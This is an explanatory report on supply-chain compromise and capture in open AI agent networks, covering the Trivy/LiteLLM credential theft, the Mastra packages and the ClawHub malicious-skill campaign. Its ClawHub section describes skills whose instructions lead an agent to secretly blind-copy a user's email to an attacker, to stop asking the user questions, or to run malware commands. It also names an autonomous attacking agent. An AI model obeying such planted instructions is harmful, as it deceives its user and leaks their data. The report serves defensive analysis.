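# Supply-chain compromise and capture by a dominant implementation in open agent networks

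## The software that open agent networks share, and two ways it can fail them

An open agent network is a set of AI agents, run by many parties, that interact through public protocols, with no single body deciding who may join. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes a step, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before the next step. The parties may not know each other, but many install the same few open-source components from the same few public services, which exposes them to two risks. Supply-chain compromise is a malicious change to a component before it reaches its users. Capture occurs when whoever lawfully controls a dominant component uses that control to serve their own interests against those of the other participants.

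The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) describes early agents as sitting inside a single application, whose owner chose the model, the tools and the permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents whose several owners have agreed on common rules, and agents in "open environments" with no central authority. The closer a deployment is to an open environment, the fewer of the available controls its owner holds, partly because agents delegate work to one another. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes a chain in which a user authorises a personal agent, which hands the job to a specialist agent, which calls a third party's tool. The user has no say over that tool's software.

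Some academic work uses the term more narrowly. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) uses it for a prospective public infrastructure with its own routing, payment and reputation services. Here it also covers agents that already deal with one another over the internet without any of those services.

### The agent stack

An agent runs on several layers of software, and different people usually maintain each of them.

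- The model turns text into text, including requests to use a tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is one.
- The agent runtime calls the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through chat services such as Telegram, is an agent runtime. Reid and colleagues divide this layer into a "harness", which drives the loop, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory.
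- The protocol library lets a developer use a protocol without writing it from scratch. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which agents connect to tools and data, and its official software development kits (SDKs) have passed flaws on to the programs built with them.
- The model gateway gives one interface to many model providers and often holds the keys to all of them. LiteLLM, whose publishing credential an attacker stole, is a gateway.
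- Tools and skills give an agent things to do. GitHub's MCP server offers tools for reading code and filing bug reports. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts.
- Registries distribute the rest. npm serves JavaScript packages and PyPI serves Python packages. ClawHub, where attackers have published malicious skills, serves OpenClaw users; *MalSkills* (2026) lists skills.sh and SkillsMP beside it.

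In practice, the layers overlap. OpenClaw's documentation describes the program as a gateway, plugin host, model router and agent runtime, so its maintainers control several layers. The stack can also be divided differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses seven layers based on trust boundaries and places supply chains in an "ecosystem" layer near the top, which has received less research attention than attacks on the model or its tools.

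A skill may also call another skill, install an ordinary software package and contact an outside service. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) models these dependencies as a directed graph of skills, packages and services, because the usual inventory of software components, compiled from declared package lists, misses links between skills and from skills to services.

### From source code to a user's machine

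OpenClaw is itself an npm package, and its path to a user shows where a malicious change could enter. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a maintainer marks one exact state of the source code with a signed tag. An automated workflow checks the signature and rejects unsigned tags. Other automated jobs build the package and test it, including installs and upgrades on Linux, Windows and macOS. A human reviewer approves publication. The new version normally goes to a "beta" channel first and later to "latest", which npm installs from by default. Maintainers never replace a published version; they release each fix under a new version number.

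A project needs a publisher credential to upload its build to the registry. For years this was typically a long-lived token that let whoever held it publish under the project's name. A thief with a working token can skip the signed tag, the tests and the reviewer, and upload a package straight to the registry. In 2025 GitHub, which runs npm, introduced an alternative called trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from one named build workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). OpenClaw's release workflow uses trusted publishing.

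When a user runs `npm install openclaw`, npm fetches the package and everything it depends on. Developers usually specify a range of versions for a dependency, such as `^1.2.3`, which accepts any later release that begins with 1. This brings in bug fixes automatically, but it can also bring in a release that someone published an hour ago.

Indirect dependencies are harder to control. In an example from *package-locks*, a page of the npm manual, package A depends on B, B depends on C, and both A and B accept any version of their dependency below 0.1.0. When B's author publishes version 0.0.2, the next person to install A receives it. A's author can prevent this by requiring exactly version 0.0.1 of B, but can't fix the version of C in the same way because B's file sets the range for C. A malicious new version of C would therefore reach A's users even if neither A nor B had changed.

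A lock file closes this gap for anyone who installs from it. It records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, with a cryptographic hash of its contents, so that later installs reproduce the same set. OpenClaw's developers keep a lock file with their source code and review changes to it. But according to OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*, the main package carries no lock file and resolves its dependencies afresh on the user's machine. The package used to include one, in a format called shrinkwrap, so that users received the dependencies the maintainers had tested. The OpenClaw developers note that version 12 of npm then dropped support for that format. They now attach lock data to each release for people who repackage OpenClaw and are willing to verify the hashes themselves. Someone who simply installs the program may get different indirect dependencies from the ones the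 maintainers reviewed.

An npm package may contain scripts that run during installation, before anyone has started the program; npm's *scripts* lists `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` among them. Some packages need these scripts to compile code for the user's machine, but attackers have used them to collect passwords and keys immediately. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run scripts from dependencies unless the project had approved them, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the new default in July. The change prevents attacks through unapproved install scripts, but malicious code elsewhere in the package still runs when a program loads it.

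Besides the dependencies that somebody declared in advance, an agent can acquire new ones while it works. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the finite list of libraries in ordinary software with the documents and tools that an agent selects during a task. An agent repairing a broken build may install a package while nobody is watching. The project's lock file does not cover tools on a remote server, and the server's operator can change the tools between calls.

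### Compromise, inherited flaw and capture

The attack on Axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests, is a clear case of compromise. On 31 March 2026, an attacker with no right to change the library used a maintainer's npm account to publish two versions that pulled in a new, malicious package, according to Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*.

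An inherited flaw is an unintended weakness in shared code or a specification that every downstream user receives. GitLab's public advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw's installer, which could accept plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing the check that a file matches its recorded hash. Such a flaw can make a later compromise easier, but fixing it takes only a patch, while a compromise also requires removing the bad release and replacing every credential it may have exposed. For this reason, OpenClaw's maintainers stop publication when a dependency contains known malware, but do not delay it for a reported vulnerability, which they fix in a later version.

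In capture, the person who changes the code is authorized to do so, and the code does what that person intends. Checking a release's signature can reveal that it came from someone unauthorized, but this doesn't help against capture, because the rightful maintainer signed the release.

It is hard to say where ordinary maintenance ends and capture begins. For example, a maintainer might act within the project's rules but change a default in favour of a company that sponsors the project. OpenClaw is a real case to consider. OpenAI hired its developer in February 2026 (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The claim that OpenAI also sponsors the project is less certain, because it comes from an unofficial site (OpenClaw Academy, *OpenClaw Creator Joins OpenAI*). The OpenClaw project has since announced that agent tasks on OpenAI's models run by default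 through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, which takes over the inner loop that OpenClaw used to run.

The change is neither a compromise, since the maintainers made and announced it themselves, nor a flaw. It would be capture only if the controller or its sponsor gained at other participants' expense, and there is little evidence of that. The change affects people who had already chosen an OpenAI model. The maintainers give technical reasons for it, saying that the old arrangement translated between two harnesses and offered the model duplicate tools. They also promise to bring the improvements to other companies' models, but concede that OpenAI's currently get the most complete version.

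The Next Web, a technology news site, argues that OpenClaw's three million users are being steered towards ChatGPT, because OpenAI lets them use their subscriptions with OpenClaw while Anthropic, a rival developer, blocks access. But Anthropic chose to block access, so OpenClaw's maintainers can hardly have used the block to capture anyone. On these facts, the new default favours a sponsor, if OpenAI is one, but does not amount to capture.

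It would look different if the maintainers made an OpenAI model the default for every new user, or withheld an improvement from rival models even though it already worked on them. Motive is a poor test, because a maintainer can have a sound technical reason for a change that also pleases a sponsor, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. They can see who the change puts at a disadvantage and whether those people have a practical way to refuse it. The same change would be a compromise if a thief had pushed it from a stolen account.

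### Why participants converge on one implementation

Capture needs a component that others cannot easily leave, and an open standard can still produce one. MCP is a specification, a document that sets out which messages agents and tools exchange. Anyone may write an implementation, which is a program that follows the document. But a specification leaves some cases open, and a developer who meets one will usually copy the behaviour of the most popular implementation, since most of the agents and tools they connect to run it. Once enough developers have done so, that program is the dominant implementation, and its behaviour is the working standard even where the document prescribes something else.

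Documentation has the same effect, because tutorials and answered questions accumulate around the popular choice. Extensions have this effect too. *MalSkills* points out that a skill depends on the host runtime to interpret its description, invoke its code and control its access to tools. Someone who switches runtimes may therefore find that their skills no longer work as before.

Defaults may matter more than either. For example, npm comes with Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser, while a rival program, pnpm, installs packages from the same registry. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, a personal blog that took its dates from that registry, pnpm turned off dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did. In the meantime, developers could get the safer behaviour by switching programs or setting an option in npm, but those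 who did neither had to wait for npm's maintainers to change the default.

Participants benefit considerably from sharing software. When one team fixes a flaw in a shared component, every user can get the fix by updating, and nobody has to find and repair the same mistake in ten separate programs. Ten small projects would also struggle to each repeat OpenClaw's long series of release tests. Wide use also brings more people who might notice trouble. In the axios case, the attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub and npm accounts, and an outsider, Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, filed public reports of the compromise, according to Datadog Security Labs. The bad versions were available for about three hours, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group. This is one incident, and the person who raised the alarm was a security professional, but it seems doubtful that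 anyone would have been looking at an obscure library at that hour.

### How many installations a bad release reaches

A rough estimate of the reach of a compromise needs only three quantities:

$$\text{affected} = N \times s \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of all installations, $s$ is the share that run the component, and $f$ is the fraction of those that fetch the bad version while it is available.

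Wiz found axios in about 80% of cloud and code environments, and saw the malicious code run in 3% of "affected" ones. If "affected" means environments that contain axios, the code ran in $100{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.03 = 2{,}400$ of every 100,000 environments. This figure includes machines and accounts of every kind, not just agents. It also counts a gateway that holds a whole company's keys as one installation, the same as a hobbyist's laptop, and leaves out agents that never installed the package but acted on messages from an agent that had.

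The fraction $f$ depends on time. Suppose that each installation fetches fresh dependencies at random moments, at an average rate $\lambda$. Over a window of length $T$,

$$f = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With $f = 0.03$ and $T$ = 3 hours, $\lambda$ is about one fetch every four days. At that rate, $f$ would have been about 52% if the bad versions had stayed up for three days. That is an upper limit because installations fetch at different rates. Build servers that fetch many times a day account for much of the early exposure, and some machines hardly ever fetch. Even so, how quickly the bad versions are removed matters a great deal. Lock files also lower $f$. SANS, a security training institute, reports that organisations were protected if their lock files held axios at an earlier version or their build systems suppressed install scripts.

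For an inherited flaw, the window runs from the release that introduced it until each user installs the fix. This can take years, so $f$ may approach 1. For capture, $f$ is the share of users who accept the update and keep the new setting.

Running several independent implementations lowers $s$ for each of them. If one runtime has 80% of installations and a 5% chance of a bad release in a year, the expected share of installations running a compromised runtime is 4%. Four runtimes with 20% each and the same 5% risk give the same expected share, but a single bad release reaches at most 20% of installations instead of 80%, while the chance of at least one incident in the year rises from 5% to about 19%. If each of the four also has fewer reviewers and a slower security team, its own risk will exceed 5% and the expected loss will rise. If all four load the same library, one bad release of that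 library can affect them all at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Splitting the network among several runtimes therefore makes most sense where one very large incident would do far more harm than several small ones, and where the runtimes are separate, including in the libraries they depend on.

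## LiteLLM: a stolen publishing credential in a shared gateway

A shared library such as LiteLLM can undo the benefit of running several agent runtimes. CrewAI and OpenHands are separate open-source projects for building and running agents, but installing either could bring in LiteLLM as a dependency, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). On 24 March 2026, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

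Each model provider has its own web address, request format and access key. A developer who wants to use several would otherwise have to write code for each and revise it whenever a provider changed something. LiteLLM's developers do this work for more than 100 providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM can run as a library inside one program or as a proxy, a server that passes on requests from all of a company's programs.

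A gateway holds many credentials because it logs in to model providers on its callers' behalf. An agent that uses one model needs one key, but a company's gateway needs a key for every provider the company's programs use. Some of these keys belong to general cloud accounts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models alongside storage and databases. Unless the owner has restricted such a key, it may also give access to those other services.

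LiteLLM's own developers had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a single automated job in their build system could access over 230 secrets, including the credential for publishing to PyPI and keys for every model provider they integrate with.

### From a security scanner to a publishing credential

That job ran Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. The thefts began with Trivy's own build system. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and took a token with wide privileges. SOCRadar attributes this first theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, and the later attacks to a criminal group known as TeamPCP. Aqua Security replaced its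 credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and altered two small programs that developers use to run Trivy inside GitHub's build service. Build scripts often refer to such programs by a version tag, a label that anyone with sufficient rights can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags in one project and all seven in the other, so existing scripts that used those tags fetched the malicious code although nobody had edited them. The code copied any credentials it could find before the normal scan ran and gave the expected output. Aqua Security removed the bad release that evening, but the attackers got back in and published two more on 22 March.

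LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer have described how their build system made the next theft possible. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses:

- All the build steps shared one environment, so a program in one step could read credentials meant for another.
- The publishing credentials sat in that environment as long-lived values.
- The build installed Trivy without fixing its version.

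A scanner has to read the code it checks, but it has no use for a credential that publishes that code.

It is still unclear where the theft happened. Boost Security found in logs from LiteLLM's build system that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. The build didn't use the altered GitHub programs either. If Trivy was the route, Boost Security thinks it most likely that a developer or another job downloaded the bad version directly from GitHub or as a Docker image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run). CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, claims that the bad version came through the same channel that supplied the clean one in the sampled runs. The logs make that less likely but don't rule it out.

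PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed the credential, and Dholakia and Jaff call this their present understanding. Trivy is a plausible source because of the timing and because the same group claimed both attacks, but nobody has published evidence of which machine leaked the credential.

It is clearer how the attacker used the credential. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attacker bypassed the project's build and uploaded the packages directly. This fits with FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), which found that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. CloudSEK's report, however, states that LiteLLM's build produced and published the malicious versions. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts cover different stages of one attack,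 first the theft of the credential and then its use. That explanation is sensible, but it contradicts the claim that the build published the malicious versions.

### What the malicious versions did

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In the first, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. The second added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment could trigger the code, even one that did not use LiteLLM. Blocking install scripts, as npm now does, would not have prevented this.

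The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and environment variables, where programs commonly keep their model keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers managed as one), it also tried to read the whole cluster's secrets and install itself on every other machine there.

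FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, discovered the attack because a mistake in the malicious code made each new Python process start another, which crashed the machine of one of its engineers. The engineer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and an MCP plugin running in Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, so nobody had decided to install that version. Without the mistake, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

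A public warning went up on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. By then the attacker also controlled a GitHub account of the chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and used it to close the warning at 12:49. Boost Security later counted 334 comments beneath the warning. Of these, 293 were generic thanks, apparently posted through real developers' hijacked accounts, and they buried the comments that could have helped affected users. Minutes after closing the warning, the attacker used Dholakia's account to make 70 of the company's private code repositories public.

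### How long the versions were available

According to LiteLLM, the bad versions were live for about 40 minutes. According to PyPI, it was two hours and 32 minutes.

The shorter figure, which The Hacker News and SOCRadar repeat, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the timeline. PyPI received its first report one hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The GitHub warning appeared 69 minutes after the first bad version, and Boost Security notes that nobody had withdrawn the package when the attacker closed that warning an hour later. PyPI itself quarantined the package, which stops people from installing it, so its staff should know when that happened.

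Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, a repost of an article by the security company Snyk, gives about three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38. PyPI's figure of two hours and 32 minutes would put the quarantine at 13:11 if counted from the first upload, or 13:24 if counted from the second, so the two accounts differ by less than half an hour. The longest estimate, about five and a half hours in Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, runs until PyPI deleted the files at about 16:00, well after the quarantine.

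LiteLLM's developers also use 16:00 as the end of the period that users should check. This is a sensible precaution because a company's own cache could have kept supplying the package after PyPI stopped.

### From downloads to victims

Trend Micro, a security company, reported 3,408,615 downloads of LiteLLM in one day. Combining this with a window of three hours gives a naive estimate of the exposure:

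$$3{,}400{,}000 \times \frac{3}{24} = 425{,}000 \text{ downloads.}$$

PyPI counted a little over 119,000 downloads of the two bad versions, or 28% of that estimate. Three corrections account for the difference. PyPI's shorter window lowers the estimate to about 359,000. The estimate's daily download figure is also too high. PyPI says people install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and the midpoint, 2.5 million a day, lowers the estimate to about 264,000. The remaining gap comes from installations that specified a different version. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the latest release.

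That last percentage is itself an estimate, since it assumes that traffic on the morning of 24 March was typical for the week.

Willison (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Hack* that Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch used public PyPI data to find a lower count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. That is about 1,020 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in PyPI's count. The rates are similar, so the totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. If PyPI is right about the window, its total is the better one.

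Neither number is a count of victims. A build server that reinstalls its packages for each of 50 code changes adds 50 downloads, even if it exposes the same keys every time. PyPI Stats' *pydantic-ai-litellm*, a page of download figures for a related package, notes that such counts may include automated builds and mirrors (copies of the registry kept elsewhere). Some people may also have downloaded version 1.82.7 without loading the component that contained the malicious code. But download counts can also be too low, because a company that downloads a package once to an internal mirror may then install it on hundreds of machines.

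Many of the people exposed had never heard of LiteLLM. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on it and found that 88% allowed the compromised versions to be installed. Library authors normally leave locking dependency versions to whoever builds the finished application, so this does not mean they were careless. But an agent tool that someone installs directly may come without a lock file, as OpenClaw does.

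### What the thefts led to

The most serious confirmed harm came from the Trivy stage. The Hacker News collected the statements of three affected organisations or their investigators:

- CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy compromise. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.
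- Checkmarx, a security company, said that credentials stolen through Trivy let attackers into its GitHub repositories, where they published malicious software.
- Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, said that the malicious versions of LiteLLM had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity.

Of the three, only Mercor connects its losses to LiteLLM.

In August 2026 CloudSEK made a much larger claim, publishing a list of more than 2,500 companies and citing 434,000 "CI/CD pipelines potentially exposed" (automated systems for building and releasing software). CloudSEK concedes in its report that these figures are a reconstruction of exposure and do not prove that attackers compromised every company listed. It later told The Hacker News that the 434,000 were captured files and records of data theft, not separate pipelines. It would not say whether any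 company had disputed its inclusion. CloudSEK also advertises its monitoring product in the report, so it has some interest in reporting a large number.

Hudson Rock, another threat-intelligence company, reached a similar total. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, it obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files and matched 118,829 of the records in it to 2,488 corporate domains. The file counts are so close that both companies probably worked from the same archive. If so, their agreement is a useful check on how they read the files, but not independent evidence.

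The files make it likely that malicious code ran on machines that were building software for many of these companies. They are weaker evidence of what any one company lost. For example, CloudSEK lists Volkswagen with 2,242 recorded runs and no exposed secrets. Matching a file to its owner is also difficult. Hudson Rock found a record with an email address from SiriusXM, an American broadcaster, but the machine belonged to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary.

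LiteLLM was not the cause for most of the companies that did lose credentials. SOCRadar analysed the timestamps for 2,188 organisations in the data and found that theft from 2,085 of them began before 24 March, and so before the bad versions of LiteLLM existed. The earliest record is from 18:05 on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers began moving Trivy's tags. Only the other 103 organisations, about 5%, could have been first exposed through LiteLLM, and Trivy may account for some of those too. Some of the 2,085 may have lost more credentials through LiteLLM later, but the claim that the LiteLLM attack exposed 2,500 organisations goes well beyond the evidence.

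The count could still understate the eventual damage, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the credentials long after the theft. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys belonging to 157 organisations in the data, and saw a broker offering stolen files from the campaign for sale on Telegram. The stolen publishing credentials are the most worrying for other people, since each one could let a thief repeat the attack on another package. According to Datadog, the group had already done this on 27 March with Telnyx, a library for telephone services.

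### Mastra, and the control for each link

The attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents, involved fewer steps. Someone reportedly used a former contributor's account to publish over 140 packages with a malicious dependency. Because the registry still accepted the account, the attacker didn't need to steal a credential from a build system. It makes little difference here whether the former contributor or a thief used the account. The project had no reason to let either of them publish, so this was a compromise and not capture.

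Adding a malicious dependency resembles the method used against axios. Someone who reads only a package's own code could miss the change because the harmful code is in another package.

Each link in the two chains had a control that could have broken it.

| Link | Control |
|---|---|
| **LiteLLM:** attackers take a token from Trivy's build system | Keep privileged tokens out of workflows that outsiders can trigger |
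| Old Trivy credentials still work after 1 March | Cancel every old credential and confirm that none still works |
| A LiteLLM build or developer runs the bad version of Trivy | Pin Trivy to a known version by its hash |
| Trivy can read LiteLLM's publishing credential | Run scans in an environment that holds no publishing credentials |
| The attacker uploads to PyPI from outside the build | Use trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived token to steal |
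| Users' machines fetch the bad versions | Install from a lock file |
| Stolen keys remain useful for months | Replace every key that the affected machine could read |
| **Mastra:** a former contributor's account can still publish | Remove publishing rights when a contributor leaves |
| One account releases over 140 packages | Require a second maintainer to approve each release |
| Users' machines fetch the malicious dependency | Wait a few days before installing new releases |

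It is unclear where LiteLLM's credential leaked. If it was stolen from a developer's laptop, isolating the scanner would have made no difference. Trusted publishing would have helped in either case, and PyPI reports that LiteLLM has since adopted it. But the attacker also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and might have used it to start the approved release workflow, so PyPI recommends that a person review each release before the workflow can publish it.

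There is direct evidence that pinning protected users. LiteLLM's official Docker image fixed the exact versions of its dependencies, and LiteLLM reports that customers who ran the image were unaffected. Users who installed the gateway from PyPI that morning without specifying a fixed version could have received the malicious code.

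## ClawHub: malicious skills in the registry of a popular agent

Attackers on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, used their own accounts, whereas the attacker who compromised LiteLLM first had to steal a publishing credential. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. Trusted publishing would not have helped, because each malicious skill did come from the account that published it.

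### How a skill works

VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned malware-scanning service, explains that a skill is a folder containing a main file, SKILL.md, and any scripts. SKILL.md holds some metadata and the written instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent reads the folder in stages. At the start of a session, the agent reads only a short description of each installed skill. When a user's request matches a description, the agent loads that skill's full instructions, follows them, and runs whatever code they call for.

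A person who asks for a summary of a video may trigger a skill they installed weeks ago and forgot. The agent chooses the skill based on a description that the skill's author wrote. OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send data over the internet, and unless the user has confined it, a skill can do the same.

Unlike an ordinary malicious package, a malicious skill runs in the middle of a task, so an odd step can look like part of the task. Guo and colleagues give the example of a skill that reads a user's credentials under the pretext of setting up a login.

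### Harm without malicious code

Some skills do harm without containing any malicious code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions had the agent send a blind copy of every message to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. The agent sent the copies with its normal email tool, so a scanner that looked only for dangerous code would have found nothing wrong. Another skill, for the chat service Slack, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

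Digital signatures don't help much against malicious skills. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) points out that signatures and provenance records can show that nobody has tampered with a package, but not how an agent will interpret the text inside it.

It is less clear how common such attacks are. Liu and colleagues found that 532 of the 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they studied, or 84%, were in SKILL.md. But that file can contain commands to download and run a program, so the figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that worked through words alone. Guo and colleagues sorted 703 malicious skills from ClawHub by what they did, and only 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Most used written instructions to get conventional malware onto the machine. Attacks made purely of instructions may be rare, or researchers may be missing them because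 they are harder to detect.

### The campaign of early 2026

The first malicious skill that Antiy traced appeared on 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. A day later, an audit by the security company Koi, *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), made the campaign public and named it ClawHavoc.

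The skills imitated tools people were looking for, such as cryptocurrency wallets, video downloaders and connections to Google Workspace. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but it claimed that the skill needed a helper program. On Windows, this came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot look inside. On macOS, the instructions were to paste a command into the terminal. Koi identified the macOS malware as Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

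Koi and Antiy describe a person following these steps, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills that directed the agent to carry them out. The difference matters for defence because running the agent in an isolated environment limits the damage it can do, but does not protect a user who pastes the command into their own terminal.

OpenClaw's popularity made these attacks worthwhile. It had more than 141,000 GitHub stars at the time of *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Most of its users found their skills in one registry, and the program kept its settings in a standard place. Koi found a skill presented as a weather tool that read OpenClaw's settings file, where users store the keys to their model providers, and sent the contents away. To do the same across ten unpopular runtimes, an attacker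 would have to learn where each one kept its keys. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, adds that many people run OpenClaw on dedicated, always-on machines.

ClawHub gave the attackers less direct access to users than LiteLLM did, because a bad version of a popular library reaches existing users through routine installs, while a new skill has to be chosen from a catalogue. This probably explains why the attackers published hundreds of near-identical skills under different names.

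### How many skills were malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to about 17%. The highest comes from the security company Bitdefender, which, according to Unit 42, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. The table compares five other counts, including one from *MalSkills*, which applied its detector to ClawHub and six other registries.

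| Study | Sample | Method | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub around 1 February 2026 | An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit and a researcher validated each finding | Malware delivery, backdoors, credential theft | 341 (11.9%) |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including removed skills | Analysis of samples and of the accounts behind them | False installation steps, remote control, data theft | 1,184 packages; no valid percentage |
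| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public OpenClaw skills | Evaluation against a standard list of ten security risks in language-model applications | "Likely malicious" | 49 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Pattern search, then a run in a sandbox, then review by two researchers | Harmful behaviour that indicated intent | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills from seven registries | Automated detection, then manual review | Malicious behaviour, as judged by the reviewers | 400 (0.27%) |

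Copies account for most of the gap between Koi's rate and the lowest ones. Of Koi's 341 skills, 335 came from one campaign. Without that campaign, the rate falls from 11.9% to

$$\frac{341 - 335}{2{,}857 - 335} = \frac{6}{2{,}522} \approx 0.24\%,$$

which is close to the rates from the two much larger scans. Those contain mass uploads as well: one publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Since publishing another copy costs almost nothing, a percentage of listings says more about how busy one attacker was than about how many attackers there were. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to just 12 accounts, and two of those published 90% of them.

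The date of the sample matters for the same reason. A list of skills compiled on 30 January would not include the next day's mass upload, and one compiled after ClawHub's moderators began deleting skills would leave out much of it. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, of which Koi had counted 824, or nearly 8%, as malicious.

Liu and colleagues also sampled different registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These mainly index skills that people have already put on GitHub rather than taking uploads as ClawHub does, so results from them can't confirm or refute a figure for ClawHub.

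Their threshold was also the strictest. They searched the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting would have gone undetected.

To see what they had missed, Liu and colleagues examined a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed. Of these, 1.9% were attacks that unfolded over several sessions. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there were about 78 more malicious skills, and the rate rises to 0.24%. A further 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, code that would act only under conditions the test never met. Liu and colleagues don't count these as malicious, and they call their total a lower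 bound. Counting all such candidates would put the rate at about 4%.

*ClawdPwned* used a looser standard. One of its examples is a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. This is dangerous, but a shopping skill has some legitimate use for a card number, so a reviewer who required evidence of malicious intent might have left it out.

Antiy's count of 1,184 packages should not be turned into a percentage of the 3,498 skills ClawHub held when the report came out, because it includes many packages that moderators had already removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but warns that this count may be incomplete because there was no time to check everything the detectors had flagged.

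None of these studies measured how many people came to harm. That number would be

$$\text{people harmed} = \sum_i d_i \, p_i$$

where $d_i$ is the number of people who installed malicious skill $i$ and $p_i$ is the fraction of them who suffered for it. The studies count how many terms the sum has. Antiy gives a partial figure for $d$: 60 skills from one account, still available when it published, had 14,285 downloads between them. If one downloader in a hundred went on to run the malware, about 143 people lost data, and if one in ten did, about 1,430. Nobody has published an estimate of $p$. As with LiteLLM, some of the downloads may have been automated, and attackers may have added others to make their skills look popular.

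### Screening, and what still got through

ClawHub's operators first deleted skills by hand and let users report them. According to Antiy, the registry automatically hides any skill that three different users have reported.

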